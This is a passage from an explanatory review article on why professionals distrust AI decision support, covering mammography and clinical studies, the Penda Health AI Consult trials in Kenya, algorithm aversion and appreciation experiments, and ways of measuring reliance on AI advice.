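# Why people distrust AI decision support: real limitations, belief in human experts, and doubts about legitimacy

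## What it means to distrust AI advice

AI decision support is software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to give a prediction, score or recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. Radiologists use it to look for tumours on scans, judges use it to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and lenders use it to predict which borrowers will default. Professionals often give this advice little weight, sometimes even when it is as accurate as the source they prefer, and researchers disagree about why.

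*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes a typical case from a large US hospital. Its breast radiologists each read the mammograms (breast X-rays) of over 100 patients a day, at less than three minutes a patient on average. A radiologist studied the images, formed an opinion, and then clicked a button to display the AI result, which marked the spots the tool classified as malignant but gave no reasons. In most of the cases the researchers watched, the result differed from her opinion, usually because the tool had marked extra spots. She looked at them briefly, dismissed them, which one doctor called "blowing it off", and left her diagnosis unchanged.

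She could have had any of four reasons:

- The tool has real limitations, and marks so much harmless tissue that a mark is poor evidence of cancer.
- She believes that human experts are better at reading mammograms, whatever the tool's record.
- She doubts that a machine, even an accurate one, has the standing to guide a decision about a patient's cancer.
- Using the AI result could cost her reputation or legal safety if she followed it and it turned out to be wrong.

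All four lead to the same unchanged report, and more than one may be true at once. The radiologists complained mostly of false alarms, lost time and marks they couldn't understand. Published research had found that the tool detected cancers at about the same rate as trained radiologists, but that doesn't refute their complaints, since a tool can find as many cancers as a doctor and still mark a lot of healthy tissue. Lebovitz and colleagues also couldn't tell whether ignoring the tool helped or harmed patients, because the hospital lacked full information on what later happened to them.

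### Support, adoption and reliance

The mammogram tool counts as decision support because the radiologist made the diagnosis. The hospital, following regulatory guidelines, deployed it as an "aid", and the radiologists had to reach their own view before looking at its result. By contrast, a lender's system makes an automated decision if it rejects an application and sends the letter before any employee can overrule it. A person can object to such automated decisions and still welcome the same software as a second opinion.

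People can reject AI decision support at different points. Yu and Talwalkar (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, distinguish organisational adoption, which is an organisation's choice to procure and deploy a tool, from decision-maker adoption, which is a professional's voluntary and consistent use of it. Both differ from reliance, the rate at which professionals replace their first judgement with the AI recommendation. Reliance requires adoption, but laboratory experiments tend to leave adoption out because the experimenter shows participants the advice, whereas a doctor at work can choose not to open the tool.

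A hospital bought an AI tool for its breast imaging department, where radiologists checked the tool's output for every patient but hardly relied on it. A manager who counted licences or clicks would have judged the tool a success. Lung radiologists at the same hospital regularly used the results of a different tool in their diagnoses, and one called it "mission-critical".

### Why a trust survey does not measure reliance

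Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, whereas reliance is behaviour. Even experts can trust advice less without relying on it less. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Each participant diagnosed eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had produced all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The radiologists rated the advice lower when it carried the AI label, but their diagnoses were about as accurate under either label, and wrong advice reduced their accuracy in both conditions.

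The physicians in the experiment saw the advice before committing to a diagnosis, so the researchers could not observe anyone changing their mind and had to infer reliance from accuracy. The difference in ratings may also have been too small to affect decisions, as Gaube and colleagues acknowledge. Still, a hospital that had surveyed only the radiologists' opinions would have predicted a difference in behaviour that did not appear.

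*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed research on automation and found that, on average, people who trusted a system more did not depend on it much more. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) covered only six studies, but in the one that deliberately exposed people to AI errors, reliance fell less than stated trust did.

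Survey answers about trust give some indication of whether people will follow AI advice, but a weak one. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, trust ratings correlated moderately (0.425) with following the AI recommendation and accounted for about 18% of the variation between participants.

### Measuring reliance, and judging it

For numerical judgements, a common measure is the weight of advice:

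weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) ÷ (advice − first judgement)

Suppose a radiologist estimates from a hand X-ray that a child's bones are as mature as a 10-year-old's. The AI estimates 12 years, and she settles on 10.5. She has moved half a year out of a possible two, so the weight is 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 10 and 1 if she had moved to 12. If the AI had also estimated 10, the weight would be undefined, because there would be no way to tell whether different advice would have moved her.

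With a yes-or-no judgement, such as malignant or benign, researchers can count how often people switch to the AI's answer. Both measures need a record of what the person thought beforehand. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 sets of experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that in 20 of them, participants made a first decision, saw the advice and could then revise their decision. Twenty of the 22 papers tested novices, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise, which is a reason for caution about the whole field.

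Whether a weight of 0.25 is too low depends on how good the two estimates are. If the radiologist and the tool are equally accurate, and their errors are unrelated and lean in neither direction, the best weight is 0.5. If the tool's typical error is twice hers, the best weight drops to 0.2, and she has moved slightly too far. If its typical error is half hers, the best weight is 0.8, and she has moved far too little. She may also know something about the child that the X-ray doesn't show, which would justify a lower weight in that case. A low weight is therefore a mistake only if a well-informed person in her place would have given the tool more weight.

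In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define the level of reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and both recommendations, and who uses Bayesian updating (the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence) to work out correctly which is more likely to be right. Someone below that level under-relies on the AI, and someone above it over-relies.

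A second kind of error is what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. If the ideal decision-maker would side with the AI in 30 of 100 disagreements, a radiologist who also sides with it 30 times, but in the wrong cases, has the right level of reliance and still gets worse results. Appropriate reliance therefore means following advice when it is better than one's own judgement and setting it aside when it is worse.

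"Better" is ambiguous, though. Many researchers grade each decision by how it turned out. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) classes a user who abandons a correct answer for wrong advice as over-relying, and one who keeps a wrong answer against correct advice as showing "incorrect self-reliance". Fok (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, objects that this makes good judgement depend on luck. Two loan applications might have identical details and receive identical AI advice, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults. Grading by outcome makes it right to follow the advice for one and wrong for the other, though nobody could have told them apart. Fok would instead grade the strategy, so that a person relies appropriately if they accept advice when the AI is expected to do better than they would. This seems fairer to professionals, who have to decide before they know the outcome.

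Judging doctors' use of AI advice by outcomes can give a very different result from judging it by strategy. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that dermatologists switched to the AI's answer in 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where they had been wrong and the AI right. They kept their own answer in 487 of the 569 cases (86%) where they had been right and the AI wrong. Judged by outcomes, they were good at resisting bad advice and poor at using good advice. The totals also allow a rough check of their strategy. Of the 1,953 cases in which exactly one side was right at the start, the AI was right in 71%, and the dermatologists finished with the correct answer in 626, or 32%. Always siding with the AI would have more than doubled their number of correct answers. Doctors who knew the AI's record in these cases should therefore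 have switched to its answer much more often, though it is harder to fault those who didn't know it.

People need some way of learning that record. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss reasoning questions with chatbots that had given either consistently right or consistently wrong advice. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so the helpful chatbot gained no advantage from its record of good advice. The breast radiologists were closer to the participants without feedback, because they seldom learned how their patients fared in the long run.

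### Legitimacy is separate from accuracy

People can judge advice by whether it improves a decision, but they can also ask whether a procedure should influence the decision at all. Perceived legitimacy is the belief that a decision procedure is proper and entitled to acceptance, regardless of whether its result is correct.

An accurate procedure can lack legitimacy. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) imagine a health insurer that uses a score for a customer's risk of future illness to raise her premium or refuse her cover. Independent agencies have certified the system. Paaßen and colleagues expect that she would distrust it anyway, and they think she might be justified because the insurer profits from high estimates, she cannot see how the score is calculated, and perhaps a machine should never make so serious a decision. This is a thought experiment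 without survey data, and the worry about profit is partly about accuracy. The objection to a machine making the decision is the one most purely about legitimacy, because no improvement in the score would answer it.

Expert testimony in court is the opposite case. A probation officer who predicts whether a defendant will offend again can easily be wrong, yet courts accept the testimony, in part because the defence can cross-examine the officer. One lawyer whom Yu and Talwalkar interviewed complained that AI risk scores now replace such testimony without the same protections. That complaint could apply even if the score were more accurate than the officer. In practice, doubts about accuracy and legitimacy overlap, since cross-examination can also expose errors.

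### Trust and distrust of the same system

Paaßen and colleagues argue that a person can trust and distrust a system at the same time, and that this is often sensible, because someone who understands a system will trust it for the tasks it was trained for and distrust it beyond them. One of the breast radiologists trusted her tool to find tiny calcium deposits, which can be an early sign of cancer, but distrusted it to pick out the ones that mattered. She said that it "sees those calcifications better than I do", but that it also picked up many that were "neither here nor there".

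Some statistical evidence supports treating trust and distrust as separate attitudes. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the most common trust questionnaire on 1,485 people who had watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. Its designers meant it to measure a single quality, but the answers fitted two, trust and distrust, better. Part of this split may come from wording, because people often answer negatively phrased questions differently from positive ones.

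Clinicians' stated trust in AI also varies with how ill the patient is. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 emergency and critical care clinicians at one US health system. For stable patients, 75% expressed trust in AI, compared with 44% for critically ill patients in intensive care. Strong distrust rose from 2% to 12%, or from one person to about seven in this small sample. The clinicians were asked about hypothetical patients, so the figures show how stated trust varies with the task, but not how much their reliance on a working tool would vary.

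## The case that distrust reflects real limitations

Professionals may discount AI advice because the systems are unreliable in ways that matter to their work. Emergency clinicians, for example, say they trust AI less when a patient is critically ill. A careful person would treat a tool whose mistakes she can't foresee the same way, because a mistake does more harm when the patient is that sick, though prejudice could also explain the clinicians' distrust.

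The argument at its strongest has three premises:

- AI systems make mistakes that their users can't predict.
- A system's accuracy on a test set, the past cases on which its developers measured it, doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on the patient or client at hand.
- The user often can't check the reasoning behind the advice.

A professional in this position can't tell whether the advice is good in a given case, and she can't rely on the published accuracy either. It is therefore rational for her to give the advice less weight than that accuracy would suggest.

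Suppose a doctor gets 80% of yes-or-no diagnoses right, a tool gets 90% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 26% of cases, with the tool right in 18% and the doctor right in 8%, so the tool is right in about 69% of the disagreements. If the doctor can't tell which disagreements those are, and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, she does best to side with the tool every time. Unpredictable errors and hidden reasoning stop her from picking out the good advice, but they aren't a reason to ignore all of it.

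If the tool's accuracy drops to 75% in her clinic, it will be right and she will be wrong in 15% of cases, while she will be right and it will be wrong in 20%. The tool will then be right in only 43% of their disagreements, so she should keep her own diagnosis. The argument for caution therefore depends mainly on whether the tool is as accurate in practice as its published results. It also depends on the stakes. If abandoning a correct diagnosis does twice as much harm as correcting a wrong one does good, the tool has to be right in more than two-thirds of disagreements before she should follow it, and 69% is only just above that threshold.

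### Why accuracy can drop in practice

Test cases can differ from real ones in the patients, the equipment and the local rules. The problem is worse for large language models, which can respond to almost any request. As Paaßen and colleagues point out, people use these models far beyond the purpose of their training, so a model's reliability on one task may be a poor guide to its reliability on another. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, argue that existing medical tests of these models often miss the complexity of health systems with few resources. They cite earlier research in which models performed differently on African medical questions than on questions from US exams.

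The best evidence of how this happens in practice comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see clinical officers, who aren't physicians but are licensed to diagnose and prescribe. In 2024 Penda gave them a tool called AI Consult, which sent visit notes to one of OpenAI's language models and returned comments. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and group discussions with 42 staff. Most of those who discussed the tool's answers valued them, but they said it sometimes recommended drugs that weren't available in Kenya or tests that their clinics didn't do. It also mistook a local brand of cough syrup for an antibiotic.

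Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, found similar mistakes in the clinics' records. The model read "FGC", clinicians' shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, without allowing for Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. A US medical exam would probably not reveal either weakness.

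These examples support the claim that accuracy can drop in practice, but they weaken the other two premises. A clinical officer who has seen a few such mistakes can predict that the tool will make errors with brand names and abbreviations. She can also check some of the advice, because it comes in words and she knows what the pharmacy stocks. The breast radiologists had far less information for judging their tool's output, because it gave no reasons.

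Omissions are harder to catch because a clinical officer who hasn't thought of the missing diagnosis herself will see nothing on the screen to make her consider it. Physicians who reviewed the Kenyan records found 37 responses that were potentially harmful because they left out an important possible diagnosis.

### How often the advice was harmful

Agweyu and colleagues had a panel of physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. In each, a clinical officer had written notes, requested the tool's most detailed feedback, and then completed the record. The advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet 115 responses (7.8%) contained an actively harmful recommendation. The 99% includes advice that "mostly" matched the guidelines, so a response could be counted as a match and still contain a harmful recommendation, such as a bad prescription.

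The 7.8% probably overstates the danger. The physicians rated 37 of the 115 responses as major concerns and 78 as minor, and follow-up found no patients harmed as a result. The researchers audited the major concerns and found that many were judgement calls. Most involved an omission, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinical officer had already written down, rather than a new harmful suggestion.

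Ignoring the tool wasn't safe either. The physicians had safety concerns about 37% of the clinical officers' original notes, and in 9% of all records they thought the possible harm was severe or life-threatening. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 7.8%, because the physicians answered different questions about the notes and the advice. Still, they show why the decision to use the tool should depend on whether it corrects more mistakes than it causes, not on its errors alone.

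Clinical officers left their notes unchanged in 917 visits, or 62%. Not all of these show distrust, because in many visits the physicians saw no risk in the original notes and there was little to correct. But in 362 of them, the clinical officer kept a risky plan even though the tool had given helpful guidance. The results may not apply to every visit, because staff chose when to ask for help and may have done so for harder cases.

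### Fewer errors, but no clear benefit to patients

Penda then rebuilt the tool so that it ran in the background during every visit. It showed a green tick for no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and, for a serious one, a red pop-up that the clinical officer had to acknowledge. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinical officers with and without this version. Physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool.

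OpenAI funded this study and helped analyse it. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from CODEX at the University of California, San Francisco, praised the real-world test. But it cautioned that the gains may be inflated, because the clinics started with unusually high error rates and the researchers measured diagnostic errors in a non-standard way.

The coloured alerts were informative but far from conclusive. The physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the last alert about treatment was red, and in 34% where it was green. A clinical officer who took green to mean that the treatment had no errors would often have been wrong, at least by the physicians' standards.

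A stricter test followed in 2025, a cluster-randomised trial that assigned the tool at random to clinical officers rather than to individual patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published it in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial involved 103 clinical officers, and its main analysis covered 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts, which occurred in 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it.

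The raw percentages slightly favour working without AI, but the clinics didn't contribute equally to the two groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the group without AI. After adjusting for clinic and clinical officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial couldn't show whether the tool helped.

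Even so, experts who reviewed 2,000 of the records judged that the tool had improved decisions. The odds that a record contained an appropriate diagnosis, or an appropriate treatment plan, were about 1.7 times as high in the AI group. There are several possible reasons why this didn't lead to clearly fewer failures:

- About 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. The researchers had expected more failures and had planned the trial to detect a larger effect.
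- Much of what happens to a patient after a visit depends on things other than the care in the clinic.
- The clinical officers were free to ignore the advice, and those with the tool could pass on what they learned to colleagues without it.
- Penda already audited its care closely, so the tool may have had fewer mistakes to correct than it would elsewhere.
- Some benefits may take longer than 14 days to appear.

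The tool may also have improved the records more than the care, because the experts judged written notes and the tool prompts people to write fuller ones. The trial found no clear change in how often clinical officers prescribed antibiotics correctly for fever, or in how they treated high blood pressure. However, these subgroups were often small, and spending on antibiotics fell slightly.

The trial makes a large benefit unlikely but is compatible with a small one, with estimates ranging from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A clinical officer could fairly say she hasn't seen proof that the tool helps patients, but she would have less reason to call it dangerous. The researchers traced no serious adverse event to the tool, and experts rated 92% of 1,000 red-alert responses as definitely or mostly safe, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

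### How often current models guess

In the records review, the 2025 study and the trial, Penda's tool ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have long overtaken. Newer models know more, but many still guess when they don't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests this with 3,000 open questions from six fields, including health and law. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the test, reports a "hallucination rate", which is in effect a guessing rate:

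guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Leading models differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer when they can't give a correct one. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, did so 59% of the time in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at high effort, did so 4% of the time.

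A model with a low guessing rate isn't necessarily more accurate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%. Its net score, roughly the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it gets about 12% wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it doesn't answer correctly. A lawyer who can easily look up a citation might prefer a more accurate model even if it guesses more, but one who has no time to check might do better with a model that declines to answer rather than guess.

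The rates also change quickly. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92% for its predecessor. Both figures come from an older version of the test, which *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced with 6,000 questions. In October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and corrected faulty ones, so comparing the 51% with the later 59% doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse.

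AI models differ too much in how often they guess for the same level of distrust to suit them all. Someone who learned to be suspicious from a model that guessed nine times out of ten would be far too suspicious of one that guesses one time in 25, and someone used to the second model could be badly misled by the first. None of these figures applies to a mammogram tool, which doesn't answer factual questions.

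These results also don't show the error rate of a tool like Penda's. The test measures factual recall, whereas a clinic's tool works from a patient's notes, and Penda's later version also had a summary of the relevant guidelines. To decide how far to rely on a tool, a professional needs to know how it has performed on cases like hers.

### When experts dispute the right answer

Even a local record of a tool's accuracy may be unreliable, because someone has to decide which answers were correct. Developers train and test tools against labels, known as ground truth, which often record experts' conclusions. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed managers at a major US hospital as they evaluated five AI tools. All five had high reported accuracy, but none met expectations when the hospital tried them. The managers came to suspect the labels,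 which captured what experts concluded but not how experts deal with uncertainty. For instance, a label might read "benign" without recording that the radiologist had compared the image with last year's and asked a colleague.

A radiologist can accept that a tool scored 95% and still doubt that it is right 95% of the time. The score measures how often the tool agreed with the people who wrote the labels, and she might have disagreed with them.

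The Kenyan studies show how serious such disagreement can be. Korom and colleagues had two physicians independently rate 1,387 of the visits. They used Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement on whether there had been an error. Kappa is 0 if raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. The values ranged from 0.22 to 0.29, although the physicians had received training and reference examples. In the earlier review of 1,469 records, one evaluator raised 10 of the 37 major safety concerns.

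Disagreement among the physicians who rated the visits is a good reason to doubt a precise accuracy figure, but it gives a clinical officer little reason to prefer her own judgement to the tool's. If physicians can't agree on whether a treatment was wrong, she can't be sure that the tool was wrong when it contradicted her. Korom and colleagues also had two language models rate the visits, and the models agreed with the physicians more closely than the physicians agreed with each other. The disagreement also doesn't explain the lower error rates in visits that involved the tool. The raters didn't know which visits those were, so random mistakes in their ratings would tend to hide a difference between the groups.

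Researchers can avoid relying on disputed labels by measuring patient outcomes. The trial did this, but treatment failures were too rare to give a clear answer.

### Whether distrust follows the flaws

A system's flaws can make caution rational without being the reason a particular person is cautious. Distrust is warranted if it is based on the system's actual weaknesses in the task at hand and changes as those weaknesses change. A clinical officer with warranted distrust would be wary of the tool's advice on local drugs, where it often makes mistakes. She would be more receptive when it pointed out signs of anaemia in a blood test, as it did for one 25-year-old woman who had originally been diagnosed with only a runny nose.

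Some of the distrust at Penda started with real flaws in the tool. In interviews with Obong’o and colleagues, staff described specific mistakes. Agweyu and colleagues think that such mistakes made clinical officers lose confidence in the tool and ignore its good advice as well.

The clinical officers don't seem to have been able to spot the flaws. In the review of 1,469 records, they fully or partly followed 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice, the opposite of what well-aimed distrust would produce. This may be partly because, according to the audit, some of the harmful advice endorsed what the clinical officer had already written, so she "followed" it by changing nothing. The figures may therefore partly reflect people sticking to their own plans, whatever the tool advised.

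Some clinical officers also seem to have used the tool less because they were confident in their own judgement. They told Obong’o and colleagues that they consulted it only for complex or unclear cases. This saves time, and it does no harm if they are usually right when they feel sure. But their choice of cases depends on how they rate themselves and has little to do with where the tool is weak.

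In the trial, experts reviewed how clinical officers had responded to 1,000 red alerts and judged the response unjustified in 716 cases. The officers had rejected the advice outright in at most 232 of these. In the rest, they had followed at least part of it, so their responses can't be divided simply into trust and distrust.

Neglected alerts may not reflect distrust. In the first weeks of the 2025 study, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same share whether or not the clinical officer could see the alerts. Penda's managers checked the alerts and found them generally sound. They then coached staff and showed each clinical officer how she compared with her peers, and engineers sped up the software, which had been too slow to deliver some alerts in time. The share fell to 20% among clinical officers who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among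 the others. Because these changes were made together, nobody can say how many of the early alerts clinical officers had read and rejected, and how many had arrived too late.

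## The case that people believe human experts are better

Some of Penda's clinical officers seem to have used AI Consult less because they trusted their own judgement. Many people may believe more generally that a trained human will do better than a machine, and they would then discount advice even from a tool with no serious flaws. This belief is about accuracy rather than legitimacy, so evidence can show whether it is right.

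### Clinical versus statistical prediction

Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas decades before modern AI. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts of a case in her head. In statistical prediction, a formula combines the facts, for instance by adding points for a prisoner's age and past offences to predict whether he will break parole. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) and found that the formulas did better.

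Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, describe earlier research comparing experts with formulas. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) showed that experts did worse than simple formulas at tasks such as clinical diagnosis. Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas beat human forecasters by 10% on average. The humans sometimes did better, but much less often.

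Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, trace the first scholarly mention of distrust in algorithms to Meehl's book, which described experts' scepticism about the findings. Similar anecdotes circulated for decades. Scholars suggested that people distrust algorithms because they want perfect forecasts, or because they think formulas can't learn or ignore what is particular to an individual, but there was little experimental evidence for any of these explanations.

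### Harsher judgement of a machine's mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In their first study, 361 people played business school admissions officers and were asked to predict how well real past students had done compared with their classmates. They used facts from each application, such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

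The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. The first made 15 practice predictions and learned the true results, the second saw the model's predictions and the true results, and the third did both. The fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

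Participants would have earned $1.78 on average with the model and $1.38 with their own predictions. Yet in all four studies that made the comparison, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, including in one study where the alternative was another participant's predictions. Most people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. Even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one study that difference could have been due to chance. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion, a preference for a human source over an algorithm that performs as well or better.

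They attribute this to people judging a model's mistakes more harshly than a human's. In all four studies, people became less confident in the model after seeing its results. Seeing the human's results made them less confident in the human in only one study, even though the human made larger errors.

Participants' other answers suggest a possible reason. They thought the model was better at weighing information consistently, but humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If they were right, it makes sense to forgive a human, who may not repeat an error that a fixed formula will make again. But the participants themselves improved little in the second study, where their average error was 29.1 percentiles over 15 practice rounds with feedback and 28.6 over the next ten predictions. Years in a real job might teach people more, but developers can also improve an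 AI tool after it makes mistakes, as Penda's engineers did.

Another proposed explanation is that people want perfect forecasts and choose the human because they think a human is more likely to make one. Dietvorst and colleagues found no support for this. In every group they asked, participants thought the model was more likely to make a perfect prediction.

People may also expect machines to be flawless, and so react badly to errors they would forgive in a person. In the largest study, with 1,036 participants, the task was to rank US states by their number of airline passengers. People who had seen no results expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when the true figure was 6. They also overestimated themselves, expecting about 17 when the true figure was 2. Those who saw the model's results estimated about 15 for the model, and those who saw their own results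 estimated about 8 for themselves, so both estimates were roughly half as high. Unrealistic expectations therefore can't be the whole explanation, because people had them about both the model and themselves, yet lost significant confidence only in the model.

The double standard doesn't appear in every experiment either. In later experiments with loan applications and simulated X-rays, participants trusted a human expert more than an AI system, but a single obvious mistake reduced their trust in the AI no more than their trust in the human.

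Beliefs about accuracy also can't explain all the choices that Dietvorst and colleagues observed. In the airline study, some participants who had seen the model's results still thought it was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, but only 55% of them bet on it. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. Some participants apparently preferred human judgement even when they didn't think it was better.

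### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice, and could then revise their guess. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. Some participants were told that it came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average estimate of people in an earlier experiment. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those people's estimates. Two further experiments used the same method for predicting songs' chart positions and for guessing how attractive one stranger would find another.

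| Task | Weight of advice, attributed to people | Weight of advice, attributed to an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predicting songs' chart positions | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 0.26 | 0.38 |

Logg and colleagues called this algorithm appreciation, meaning that people give more weight to advice because it comes from an algorithm. After seeing the materials for the romance experiment, 119 researchers predicted, on average, that participants would instead favour advice from people.

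The two sets of findings are compatible, because Logg's participants never learned how accurate the algorithm had been. Dietvorst's participants also preferred the model or were indifferent before they saw any results. When Logg and colleagues repeated this part of the airline study, 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own.

Neither set of experiments is a good test of whether people think human *experts* are better, because Dietvorst's human forecasters were laboratory participants and online workers, and Logg's human advisers were mostly ordinary participants. Someone might follow an algorithm over a stranger's guess about a photograph and still prefer a dermatologist to an algorithm.

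Logg and colleagues recruited 70 US national security professionals and compared them with 301 members of the public on the weight-estimation task and three forecasts about business and world events. Laypeople again relied more on advice from the algorithm than on advice from people. The professionals relied little on advice from any source, which looks more like confidence in themselves than a preference for human advisers. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the laypeople's, but this is weak evidence because there were only three forecasts and the advice on one of them was badly wrong.

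People also underuse advice from other humans. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people. On average, they moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. If a doctor moves a third of the way towards an AI estimate, she may treat everyone's advice that way. To tell whether she distrusts AI in particular, researchers need to know how far she would have moved if a colleague had given the same advice.

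Even when people show algorithm appreciation, they may still give algorithms too little weight. In another of Logg's experiments, participants knew that the algorithm had drawn on estimates from 314 people and that the human advice came from one person picked at random. They gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the person's a weight of 0.24. By the researchers' standard, the best weights were 1 for the algorithm and 0.5 for the person, so participants underweighted the algorithm's advice more than the person's.

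### Feeling unique, and feeling that one understands doctors

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* that when a healthcare provider was an AI rather than a human, people were less willing to use the care, would pay less for it, and responded less to differences in how well providers performed.

Longoni and colleagues attribute this partly to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that an AI provider will overlook what is unique about the patient. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted medical AI more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI care as personalised, when the patient was someone else, and when the AI only supported a human provider's decision.

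A patient who worries about the software's use in her own care but not in other people's would find that difference hard to justify on grounds of accuracy. Software that overlooks unusual features will overlook them in other patients too, so she needs some reason to think she is more unusual than they are.

The findings also suggest that uniqueness neglect explains patients' reactions to automated care better than doctors' reactions to AI decision support. The resistance disappeared when people were deciding for someone else and when the AI supported a human's decision, and both are true of a doctor using a diagnostic tool. She might still worry that the tool will miss something unusual about her patient, but these experiments didn't test doctors.

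Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) pointed out that participants in this research took the AI's accuracy into account. They preferred the human when the two providers had equal records, but preferred the AI when they knew it had the better one. In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* (2020), Longoni and colleagues agreed that resistance is one consideration among several. A patient might dislike automated care and still choose it because it is cheaper or more accurate. People therefore overstate the research when they cite it, as they sometimes do, as evidence that patients would refuse AI however good it was.

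The other explanation is that people think they understand human experts better than AI. They complain that AI is a "black box", though they can't see how a doctor reaches a diagnosis either. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) argue from five experiments with 2,699 people that people overestimate how well they understand doctors' decisions, and that this illusion adds to their reluctance to use medical AI. A patient may feel that she knows how a dermatologist recognises skin cancer because she can imagine looking at a mole and thinking about it, but she might have little to say if asked which features matter and how much.

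This weakens one common objection to AI, that its reasoning is hidden while a human's is open. But being able to question a doctor is still a practical advantage. Doctors know far more than patients about how other doctors reason, so the illusion may be smaller among them.

### How large the preference for humans is

Two meta-analyses from 2025, each of which combined hundreds of results, give a much better idea of how common these attitudes are. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI, with a Cohen's d of −0.21. This measure expresses a difference between averages in terms of how much individuals vary:

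d = (average response to AI − average response to humans) ÷ standard deviation

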